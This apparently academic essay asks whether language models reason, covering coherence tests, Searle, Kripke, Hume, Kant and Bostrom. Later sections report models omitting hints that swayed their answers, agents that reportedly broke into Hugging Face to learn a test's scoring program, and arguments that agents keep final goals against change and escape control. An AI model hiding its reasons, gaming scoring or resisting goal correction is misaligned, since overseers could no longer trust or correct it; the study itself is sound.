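Larger models are generally more coherent, though not on every test. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500, and looked for utilities that explained the choices. The fit was better for larger models, and circular preferences fell below 1% in the largest. Andrews reports that E. Ajayi, A. Chowdhury and S. Lazar found substantial incoherence in such preferences in 2026, in a harder test that systematically varied the options. Both results can be correct, because utilities that predict most choices between very different outcomes may fail when the outcomes differ only in a number. In choices about waiting, the larger Qwen3-8B required more money for a longer delay, as one would expect, while Qwen3-4B required less. But in Buchanan and Foster's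 tests, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was more easily swayed by a worse third option than any of the smaller models.

The number of questions matters because each new answer can contradict any earlier one. Three options give three pairs and one set of three that could be circular, while twenty options give 190 pairs and 1,140 such sets. A model whose choices are circular in only one set out of a hundred will therefore probably pass the small test and almost certainly fail the large one. The same model can look coherent in a study that reports the share of failures and incoherent in one that reports whether there were any.

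Many of these tests also appear in the text models are trained on. Textbooks explain how to compare a gamble with a sure sum, and nearly every account of the urns mentions that people choose the known one. A model could calculate averages or avoid the unknown urn because it recognised the problem, and then behave differently when the same choice arises in an unfamiliar form in a plant. Nobody has shown how much of the results this explains. Researchers can reduce the risk by generating new problems, which is easy because the tests need no correct answers.

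The choice of models is another reason for caution. Tak and colleagues mostly used models small enough to run on a single computer, and Buchanan and Foster excluded reasoning. The strongest model Yamin and colleagues tested was GPT-5, which has since had several successors. The results for Qwen3-4B are good evidence that reasoning can improve coherence, but weak evidence of how coherent the best current models are.

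### Training a model to be coherent

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models look irrational partly because we judge them by standards they weren't trained to meet. If so, training them on coherence should help, and several experiments suggest that it does.

Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they could learn only from the flights the user picked. The models used this evidence poorly. The researchers then trained them to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly, copying even the wrong guesses it made in early rounds. The models improved greatly. They also did better on tasks outside their training, which suggests they had learned something about using evidence, not just about flights.

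A model can become more coherent without being trained for coherence. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent with one another. This makes sense because probabilities that contradict each other cannot all be accurate, although forecasts can be coherent and still be wrong.

Andrews proposes using his scores directly as penalties in training, though he did not try this. The penalties would need no human judgments, and if a model reduced them to zero on a set of problems, its answers to those problems would be consistent with some set of credences and utilities. But the model might learn an easy way to pass, such as always dividing its budget equally, so researchers would also have to keep rewarding it for useful answers.

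Buchanan and Foster also trained particular preferences into Llama 3.1 8B. They gave one copy a target β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another a target of 0.0045. On new investments, the copies had β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both became much better at treating identical options equally, scoring over 0.98. The more cautious copy's score for ignoring an inferior third option fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958.

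The same method could just as easily have produced a reckless investor. Mazeika and colleagues found that some of the models with the most consistent preferences valued people's lives differently depending on nationality. These valuations would not lower a model's score on any test of coherence, and training the models to be more coherent might only make them apply the valuations more reliably.

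## Is computing an answer the same as reasoning to it?

A model can pass every test of coherence without drawing any conclusion for a reason. The program that always spends half its budget on each good gets a perfect score, though it doesn't base that split on anything about oil or filters. Some critics think no computer draws conclusions for reasons. They accept that a machine may reach the right conclusion, but deny that it does so because its premises support it. On this view, the controller that applies Bayes' rule differs from a relay only in being more complicated.

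### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) directed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers no. This looks like reasoning, because the story doesn't say whether he did.

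Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules telling him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches contain background facts about restaurants, a story and some questions, and he is handing out answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what Schank's computer does, and he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If Searle is right, the man in the room can hand out the answer that a customer left a hamburger uneaten when he has concluded, at most, that one shape goes with another.

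Searle accepted that machines can think. He counted the brain as a machine, and thought that another machine with the same causal powers could think too. But he argued that running a certain program is not enough to make a machine think.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as the objection that Searle is looking for understanding in the wrong agent. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so nothing in the system could.

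That last step doesn't follow. Suppose the rules were really instructions for playing chess, written in a code that a man could follow without ever having heard of the game. He memorises them, manipulates the numbers in his head, and beats a grandmaster by post. He can't say what a bishop is, but we could hardly explain his win without mentioning the threats he made and the traps he avoided, so something in him is playing good chess without his knowing it.

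To the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replied that the two are nothing alike. The English one knows that hamburgers are food, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". His opponents deny that the Chinese subsystem knows only this, so he needs a further argument. He can fairly complain that their only evidence that the system understands is the quality of its answers, which he doesn't accept as sufficient. The thought experiment therefore shows that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but leaves open whether the system does.

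Most people's strong intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese may be unreliable when the program is as large as a language model. A model with 70 billion stored numbers does about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it produces. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need more than 4,400 years to produce one. That slowness doesn't refute Searle's argument, but it is hard to form a trustworthy intuition about a process on that scale.

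The man also has no contact with restaurants. Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?* asks whether he would still be merely manipulating symbols if he had memory and feedback and could connect the symbols with action and experience. Searle thought that attaching a camera and motors would only give the man more symbols to process. Still, the pump controller's number for a crack goes up when there probably is one and affects whether the power stays on, so it is connected to cracks as well as to other numbers. A representationalist has reason to count it as a simple belief, whether or not it involves understanding in Searle's sense.

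### What the Tortoise would not accept

Even if a machine's symbols have meaning, the machine might move from one to the next without reasoning. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives an example of a quick, ordinary inference that someone might make on waking up:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.
3. So the streets are wet.

In a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a Tortoise accepts two premises of this kind, 1 and 2, but refuses to accept the conclusion, 3. Achilles persuades him to accept another premise, that if 1 and 2 are true then 3 is true, but the Tortoise still refuses to accept 3. Achilles would then need him to accept a further premise, that if all of these premises are true then 3 is true, and after that another, without end.

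Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference cannot just be one more premise. At some point the reasoner has to move to the conclusion without consulting any further statement. A computer programmed to store "q" whenever it has stored both "p" and "if p then q" does this easily. So the regress is no objection to machines, and it suggests that people must also eventually just move to the conclusion.

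Reasoning then becomes hard to distinguish from one thought merely causing another. Boghossian describes a depressed person whose thought that he is having fun regularly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, though he isn't inferring anything. Boghossian's explanation is that someone infers a conclusion only if he takes the premises to support it and draws it for that reason.

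In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) examine Boghossian's arguments for this requirement. One is that nobody can infer Fermat's last theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because without a proof nobody can see that the axioms support it. A language model that had memorised the theorem could print it straight after the axioms, but by Boghossian's standard it would not have inferred it.

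Some simple machines do surprisingly well by the same standard. McHugh and Way understand taking as representing the premises as supporting the conclusion, and the pump controller arguably does this. It stores the sensor's detection rate (90%) and false alarm rate (10%), which determine how strongly an alarm supports the hypothesis that the pump is cracked. If an engineer changed the stored false alarm rate to 90%, an alarm would, by the stored rates, be as likely from a sound pump as from a cracked one. The controller's credence would then stay at 0.2 and it would shut the pump down whatever the sensor reported, while the relay would still follow the sensor.

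Boghossian would probably not accept this, since he is interested in reasoning that a person does consciously. But a stricter condition is hard for people to meet. McHugh and Way point out that children and animals seem to reason although they probably lack the concept of one thing supporting another. Adults have trouble too. If a detective believes that fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it, he seems to need an inference to reach that belief, and that inference would need another belief about support. And if the belief about support leads him to the conclusion, it looks like the extra premise that failed to persuade the Tortoise.

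Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, thought the condition should be dropped. McHugh and Way agree but keep a weaker requirement. For example, it is irrational to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while also judging that horoscopes are no evidence about tests. Anyone can check a machine for this kind of conflict without settling whether it is conscious.

### Association and inference

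Critics often say that language models only associate words. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that these models don't think, because they would have to be rational if they did, and they aren't. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the premise that models must be rational if they think, because a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a student's reasoning as wrong doesn't conclude that the student never reasoned. But Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager suspect that if models think, they do so only by association, and that their thinking would therefore be neither rational nor irrational.

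Their test is whether reasons can change a transition from one thought to the next. Someone who eats lutefisk and then vomits will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that somebody had poisoned the fish. Only new experiences can weaken such a link, by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other or by adding rewards or punishments. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that the same is true of language models. They imagine a model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and so always continues "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, would gradually weaken and then break the link. When people give low ratings to a rude answer, the model learns to avoid it, much as a dog learns to avoid a shock.

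But people also influence models by talking to them. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this is the hardest case to classify, but argue that it is not rational influence either. That is difficult to accept for the best current models. If a good model has judged that a pump is sound because the sensor has been silent, and an engineer mentions that the cable is loose, the model will withdraw its judgment at once, without retraining, whereas the person who knows about the poison still feels sick. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models regularly make reasonably good inferences about many subjects, and that these go beyond memorising text. It counts even choosing which memorised text to produce as a difficult inference.

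A defender of the association view could reply that the model has merely learned to associate loose cables with ignoring sensors. The best way to decide between these explanations is to test models on new and unusual cases, and models sometimes fail these tests, as the kiwi problems described earlier show. Gottlieb and colleagues also cite evidence that these networks combine familiar parts in new ways less reliably than a system with formal rules would.

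There may be no sharp line between computing an answer and reasoning to it. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss the philosopher Cameron Buckner's view that inference is a refined form of association. His example is a lioness that has learned that giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, are safe to attack when stuck in a sandy riverbed. She judges by similarity and follows no formal rule, yet she seems to have a reason for attacking. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) similarly treats a model's reasoning as inference under uncertainty, which researchers can measure without first defining "reasoning".

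### Plus and quus

Another argument is meant to apply to every physical device, including one that follows formal rules perfectly. It uses an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Kripke defined a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. His answers are all correct for plus, but also for quus, which matches plus only when both numbers are below 57, so they don't settle which one he meant. He may insist that he meant plus, but a sceptic can reinterpret those words too. A function with a larger cut-off would raise the same problem for someone who had added larger numbers.

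*Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Ross, 1992) argues that machines do not really add. Everything a calculator does in its lifetime fits addition, but it also fits some other function that differs from addition only after the calculator has stopped working. Ross concluded that no physical fact makes the calculator compute one of these functions rather than the other, so it computes neither and only simulates adding, "the way puppets walk". Since people really do add, he argued, their thinking cannot be wholly physical.

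Looking inside the calculator can settle some cases, but not all. A circuit for quus would need an extra part to check for 57, and an ordinary adder has no such part. But consider a simple circuit that stores each result in eight binary digits. It can't go above 255, so for 200 plus 100 it gives 44, which is 300 minus 256. It is either adding and making an error, or correctly computing a different function that starts again from 0 after 255. We can't determine which by inspecting the wires, so we have to ask what the engineers wanted the circuit for. The sceptic will then ask what determines what they meant.

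That is a real difficulty, but it applies to brains as much as to calculators. A brain has finitely many cells, gives finitely many answers in a lifetime and makes mistakes. Feser (2013) reports that one of Ross's critics, Robert Oerter, charged him with inconsistency and asked how a human being who adds could escape the argument. Ross's answer is that people are not merely physical. He thinks denying that we really add would be self-defeating, because to deny it we have to think of addition itself, and not of something like quus.

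Even if Ross is right about that, it shows only that some thoughts are definite. He still needs the premise that nothing physical could be definite. Peter Dillard objected that we could invent "schmitosis", a process that matches ordinary cell division up to some enormous number of divisions and then differs. Past divisions fit both descriptions, but nobody concludes that cell division is immaterial. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that cell division has no meaning, whereas adding does. This is a fair difference, but Ross must still explain how a thought settles the answers to infinitely many sums that nobody will ever do, and calling the thought immaterial doesn't explain that.

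The argument also matters little for decisions, because a controller that will depart from Bayes' rule only after the plant has closed makes the same choices as one that always follows it.

### Calculation and judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, was alarmed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists hoped that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment. In the pump example, a program can calculate that a shutdown has the higher expected utility, but somebody first had to judge that a cracked pump was worth −100.

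Weizenbaum recalled that the computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. He thought this was the wrong question. People learn some things only by having a human body and growing up among other people, and he held that a machine without that history should not sentence anyone, even if it could produce suitable sentences. Much of this is an argument about what we should let machines do, and it could be correct even if machines reasoned well. It is weaker as an argument about their abilities than it was in 1976, because language models have learned a great deal about human life from human writing, though learning about an experience such as grief by reading differs from having it.

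Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, drew a related distinction in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He used "reckoning" for the kind of calculation computers excel at. In his view, judgment also requires an agent to hold its representations accountable to the world and to care whether they are right. For example, the controller with the loose cable reckons faultlessly from sixty silent readings, but those readings don't reflect the state of the pump. A good technician would remember that the readings are only useful if the cable works, and would check it.

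Engineers can supply part of this by building a controller that tests its table against the evidence, as Gelman and Shalizi recommended, and so treats the table as something that might be wrong. Smith would say that the engineers, not the controller, care about the pump. He argued that the methods of the time were not leading to judgment, but he did not rule out that a machine could someday have it. By his standard, a clerk who fills in a form he knows to be wrong is also only reckoning, though he is capable of judgment.

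### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A reasoning model writes out its steps, so researchers can test whether it reaches its answer in the way it describes. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. When the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as less than 20%, which fits many of the individual settings but not these averages.

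In the remaining cases, the models usually wrote a plausible argument for the answer without mentioning the hint that had influenced it. But a model can easily use such a hint without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other studies from 2025, which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault in 2025 without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, then swapped the two and asked again in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model answered yes both times and gave a different argument for each answer, which suggests that it was biased towards yes and produced arguments to fit. This was much rarer in reasoning models, at least on simple questions. GPT-4o mini did it on 13% of pairs, compared with 0.37% for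 DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

A more direct test is to alter a step. Suppose a model working out 17 × 24 writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Before it adds them, a researcher changes the 68 to 78 and lets it continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, it should now be 418. If the model still answers 408, it has either bypassed the text or corrected the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors in this way and reports that models do sometimes bypass what they have written. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses changes that each have a known target, like 418 here, and counts how often the answer moves to it. This is better than only checking whether answers get worse, since any confusing change might make them worse.

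Researchers can also detect an answer before the model writes it. In 2026 Boppana and colleagues trained probes to read the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek R1 and another large model while they were still reasoning. On easy questions, the probes could often read it long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with about the same accuracy. On hard science questions it cut at most 30%, so much more of the writing was evidently needed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites their description of the surplus text as "performative".

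A model's account of how it did something can be wrong even when its answer is right. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from the explanations people write, which don't describe the method it developed while learning to predict text.

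People, too, can give reasons for a choice that leave out what influenced it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent preferred the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent preferred the pair on the far left. The shoppers praised the knit or feel of the pair they had picked, and none mentioned its position. Lee (2023), in *Rational Machines?*, cites a study of Israeli judges who granted parole less often the longer it had been since their last break, and who would never have given that as a reason. That study is weaker evidence, because critics found that the order of cases wasn't random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break.

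Lee also warns against demanding explanations as a fix. A list of the billions of operations behind an answer is accurate but useless to a person, who can follow only a few steps. He predicts that if the law required explanations, somebody would train a machine to give a convincing one for any decision, so it could argue equally well for convicting or acquitting the same defendant. The experiments with hints suggest this worry is reasonable. A persuasive argument is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer unless changing the argument would change the answer.

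### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians can make the answer depend on the steps by using a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728 on a public list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the proof into a form that Lean accepted.

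Computers had helped with proofs long before 2026. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough for any map. They devised the argument and the computer worked through the cases, whereas in 2026 the machines found the argument as well.

A proof of this kind rules out a lucky guess, because Lean rejects a bad argument even when the theorem is true. It also rules out blind search. If a proof has fifty steps and there are twenty possible moves at each, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, so a system that finds one that works must be choosing its steps far better than chance. Turing thought this skill separated a brilliant reasoner from a footling one. A system that announces a theorem only after Lean has accepted the proof draws its conclusion because of the steps, since it would not announce the theorem if one of them were wrong. In that respect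 the model and the checker together meet a version of Boghossian's condition, although neither may meet it alone.

The checker doesn't show how the model found the steps. Lean would accept the proof whether the model understood the problem or matched it to similar ones. Searle could check the same proof by hand in his room without learning that it was about numbers. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. The original wording of problem 728 allowed trivial answers, so people first had to work out what Erdős had probably meant. Most reasoning has no such checker. Lean can confirm that 180 ÷ 260 is about 0.69, but not that the sensor detects 90% of cracks or that its cable is connected.

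### Which machines the arguments apply to

If Searle's argument works, it applies to every program, however well the program performs. No experiment or proof could answer it, though it would still allow a machine to think because of something other than its program. Ross's argument applies to everything physical, so only someone who already believes, or is willing to conclude, that human thought is immaterial can use it to separate people from machines.

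Whether machines only associate, and whether they make up their stated reasons afterwards, depends on how engineers build and train them. A model that answers easy questions without relying on its written steps may need those steps for hard ones, and a system with a proof checker cannot skip them. Smith's complaint that machines do not care whether they are right is also about their design, although nobody has shown how to build one that does care.

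On a strict reading, children and animals probably never meet Boghossian's condition, and adults often fail it, as the shoppers with the stockings did, so it would be unfair to hold it against machines alone. The looser reading suggests a practical test of whether the conclusion changes as it should when a reason is changed. An engineer could tell a controller that the sensor now gives false alarms from 90% of sound pumps. If the controller still keeps the pump running whenever the sensor is silent, it was never treating the silence as evidence.

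## Must a rational agent be able to judge its own ends?

An engineer can change the pump controller's credences by telling it that the sensor is unreliable, but can't change its utilities by arguing about what the pump is worth. The controller assigns −100 to running a cracked pump because somebody typed in that number. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether such an agent lacks something that rationality requires. David Hume thought that people never choose their ultimate aims by reason, so they are in the same position as the controller. Immanuel Kant thought that people can also use reason to judge whether an aim is justified, so an agent that can only pursue the aims it already has lacks part of reason.

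### Hume and Kant

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions". In his view, we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. He admitted that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, like the fear of a snake that turns out to be a rope, or when it leads someone to choose a means that will not work. Even then, he thought, the mistake is in the belief. If there is no such mistake, a desire is not contrary to reason, and Hume accepted that this applies to a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

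An article on superintelligence from Oxford University Press (2015) explains the view by distinguishing beliefs from desires. People should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but they can try to change the world to fit their desires. An alarm is therefore a reason to raise the credence that there is a crack, but no sensor reading could show that the −100 was wrong.

Julian Baggini, a philosopher who defends Hume, distinguishes the claim that emotion drives reason from the claim that it should. The first fits Daniel Kahneman's finding that quick, instinctive thinking usually prevails over slow, logical thinking, but psychology can't establish the second. Hume himself argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

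Kant agreed that much practical reasoning is about means. But in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he described a test that applies regardless of what the agent wants. One of his examples is a man who needs money and plans to borrow it by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't.

1. The man states the rule he is acting on: when I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to repay.
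2. He imagines that everybody follows this rule.
3. He asks whether he could still carry out his plan. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody would lend him anything.

He can't consistently want everyone to follow his rule, so reason forbids the plan however badly he needs the money. In another version of the test, Kant said we must never treat a person merely as a means. The man treats the lender this way, because the lender would refuse if he knew the truth.

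Critics object that the result depends on how one words the rule. A rule that permits false promises only to a lender called Smith on one particular Thursday would pass, because lenders would still believe promises. Kantians answer that the test applies to the rule the man is actually acting on. The claim that machines maximise utility faced the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide which details matter when describing outcomes, just as when wording a rule.

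### The saboteur's controller

Decision theory has no test like Kant's. Suppose a saboteur reverses the sign of every utility in a second controller, so that running a cracked pump is worth 100, a shutdown is worth 15, and running a sound pump is still worth 0.

| Sensor | Credence in a crack | Owner's controller | Saboteur's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 0.20 | Shuts down (−15 against −20) | Runs (20 against 15) |
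| Alarm | 0.69 | Shuts down (−15 against −69) | Runs (69 against 15) |
| Silence | 0.03 | Runs (−3 against −15) | Shuts down (15 against 3) |

The second controller always does the opposite of the first. But both have the same credences, update them by the same rule and choose the option with the higher expected utility, so they are equally rational by the standards of decision theory. A Kantian can accept these calculations and still say that the saboteur's controller fails a further test. Decision theory is therefore no evidence for Hume's view, since it doesn't address the question on which he and Kant disagree.

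Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Vassend's remark that the literature seems to have neglected the possibility of updating a utility function, although nothing in the formal theory forbids it. But it is hard to find a rule for doing so. The controller can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move its credence, because alarms are more likely when there is a crack. Philosophers do not agree on what could guide a change in utility in the same way.

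### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis, treating intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph. On this view, a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple machine may not have the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

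Someone might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good and then want it. If Hume is right, discovering what is good wouldn't be enough, because a belief about what is good can't motivate anyone without a desire. But Bostrom's claim doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, the machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

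Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. In 1984, for example, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as other people do, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

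A decision theorist could fault Parfit's man because his preferences change. On Monday he would pay a penny to exchange a pinprick on Wednesday for agony on Tuesday. Once the agony began, he would care about it in the normal way and pay another penny to change back. But a machine could be equally odd even if its preferences never changed. Suppose an engineer has left a 0 in the controller's table where the −100 should be, but only for Tuesdays. The controller's preferences are coherent, yet every Tuesday it will run pumps through any alarm, because it assigns a utility of 0 to running and −15 to a shutdown. A Humean would say that this is a mistake only in the sense that the engineer wanted something else. Parfit would say that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a wrecked pump.

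Bostrom's claim is therefore compatible with Kant's view. If Kant was right, the machine that counts sand is highly intelligent but not fully rational, and it could be just as dangerous. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the claim, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, which never reconsiders the reward its designer defines.

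Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control seems to be about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person raised to count sand could come to wonder why, and people often have to decide which of two conflicting goals matters more. If machines surpass people in this general sense, they should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that they could have just any goal.

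People do revise their goals, but Bostrom needs only the possibility of intelligent agents that don't. An agent can also reflect on its goal and keep it. If the sand-counting machine considered taking up medicine, it would compare the two options by how much sand it expected to count, and so would reject medicine. Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to keep their final goals, because an agent that changes them will do less in future to achieve its present ones. Müller and Cannon could answer that comparing options this way is not real reflection, but they would then have to show that a machine needs real reflection to escape human control.

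### Is optimisation enough?

The philosopher Sasha Mudd argued in a 2026 essay in the magazine *Aeon* that reason involves more than reaching goals efficiently. As Science and Culture Today reports, she had heard a computer scientist tell an audience that language models optimise and get better at it with experience, and that this is intelligence. She thinks this revives Hume's view of reason. She prefers Kant's view that we can also use reason to judge whether an end is worthy of us and whether pursuing it treats others as persons or as tools.

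A business column, The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* (2026), gives the example of a call centre that rewards its staff for short calls, so they begin to cut customers off. Hume could easily explain this failure as a bad choice of means, since the managers presumably wanted satisfied customers. Supporting Kant requires a case in which the means are well chosen but the end itself is at fault, such as a company that wants short calls and does not care what happens to its customers.

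Mudd also connects reason with freedom. In her view, a merely mechanical being does what its earlier states cause it to do, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined, such as a friendship repaired or a law reformed. Machines already do part of this. A chess program considers positions nobody has ever reached and plays towards the ones it rates highly, but it never proposes an aim other than winning.

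The contrast with mechanical beings has less support in Kant than it seems to. Kant wrote in 1788 that if we knew enough about a man's mind and circumstances, we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still call him free. He explained this by saying that a person also exists outside the order of causes in time. Nobody can check whether this is true of a person or a machine. So a machine does not lack reason in Kant's sense merely because earlier states determine what it does.

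Mudd points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked. The incident is a good example of pursuing a goal at other people's expense. But a Humean can explain it too, because agents that gave enough weight to other people's property would not have broken in, even if they could not judge their ends.

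In a column for *Prospect*, Mudd adds that an instrumental view of intelligence ignores the value of learning. A decision theorist can account for that value, because an agent may care how it reaches an answer as well as what the answer is.

### Does maximising utility turn rationality into ethics?

Mudd complains that optimisation leaves out ethical questions. In *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, Besold and Uckelman object to bounded optimality for almost the opposite reason. They argue that a standard based on utility alone merges rationality with ethics.

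1. Maximising utility need not have any moral quality in itself.
2. Once we use it to judge whether somebody acted well, it becomes an ethical standard, as it is in utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the most good overall.
3. If it is also our standard of rationality, nobody can act rationally but unethically, or ethically but irrationally.
4. We want to keep rational and ethical action distinct, so rationality must be something other than maximising utility.

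The second step is the weak one, because there are many ways of acting well. A teacher who calls a chess move good is not praising the player's morals. Utilitarians tell everyone to promote the general good, whereas decision theorists let an agent value anything. The saboteur's controller acts well by its own utilities while doing serious harm, so an act can be rational and unethical. Someone can also act irrationally with an ethical aim, for example by trying to save a drowning child with a rope he knows is too short when a longer one is beside it.

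Besold and Uckelman consider the objection that many people reject utilitarianism. They reply that a robot that maximised utility might then be unethical, but that it would be unclear whether it was rational, since calling it rational would mean that an agent can act rationally but unethically. Yet they had criticised the definition for ruling out that possibility. They can avoid the conflict by holding that every rational act is ethical but not every ethical act is rational, and they say they might be happy with this. However, this view is close to Kant's and needs an argument like his to support it.

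### Goals that somebody else set

Another objection is that a machine can't judge its own ends because people gave it all the ends it has, so none are its own. But people don't choose all of their ends either. They get a taste for sugar and a love of their children from evolution, and manners, ambitions and often a religion from parents and teachers. Even to choose her first end, a child would need some standard, which would also have to come from somewhere. So if an end is someone's own only when nothing else produced it, people have no ends of their own either.

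An engineer has intentions and evolution doesn't, but it is hard to see why this should matter. A woman whose parents planned from her birth that she would be a doctor may be as devoted to medicine as a colleague who came to it by accident. It matters more whether she could give medicine up if she found a good reason. The engineer can change −100 to 100 overnight without giving the controller any reason, whereas parents usually have to persuade a child. This difference is real, but a drug or a brain injury can also change what a person wants without persuasion.

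Developers don't write down all of a language model's goals either. Training can leave it with aims that nobody intended, much as evolution favoured people who had many children but gave them desires they can satisfy while using contraception. An unintended aim would not belong to the developers, but this would not make it more rational than an intended one.

Kantians don't have to decide whether an end is an agent's own by where it came from. Someone can learn from her parents not to lie and make the rule her own by understanding the reason for it. An essay in Aeon agrees with Kant and Hegel that freedom makes humans unique, but suggests that we might break it down into parts and recreate it in machines.

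Perhaps an end becomes an agent's own when the agent cares about it. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is "that computers don't give a damn". Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from most animals in having desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. A machine could have something similar. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goals include becoming an agent motivated by compassion. If caring also requires feeling, we would need to know whether a machine is conscious to know whether it cares, and there is no agreed test for consciousness.

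Caring about an end would still not be enough to judge it, since a fanatic can care intensely about a cause he has never questioned. Judging may not require caring either, because a judge can assess a claim in which she has no stake. Caring may explain what makes an end the agent's own, but the end could still be a bad one.

### How much coherence can explain

Humeans reply that most of what we call judging our ends is making them consistent with one another. The person brought up to count sand may stop because she is lonely, or because she learns that nobody will ever use the total. In the first case another desire outweighs the counting, and in the second she loses a false belief. Bostrom lists four situations in which even a machine could have reason to change a final goal:

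- Others would trust it more if they could verify that it valued keeping its agreements.
- Others have wishes about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It wants to have different motives, such as compassion.
- Part of its utility function takes up more storage or processing than its rare use is worth.

In each of these the machine changes one goal for the sake of something else it wants, so Hume could accept them all.

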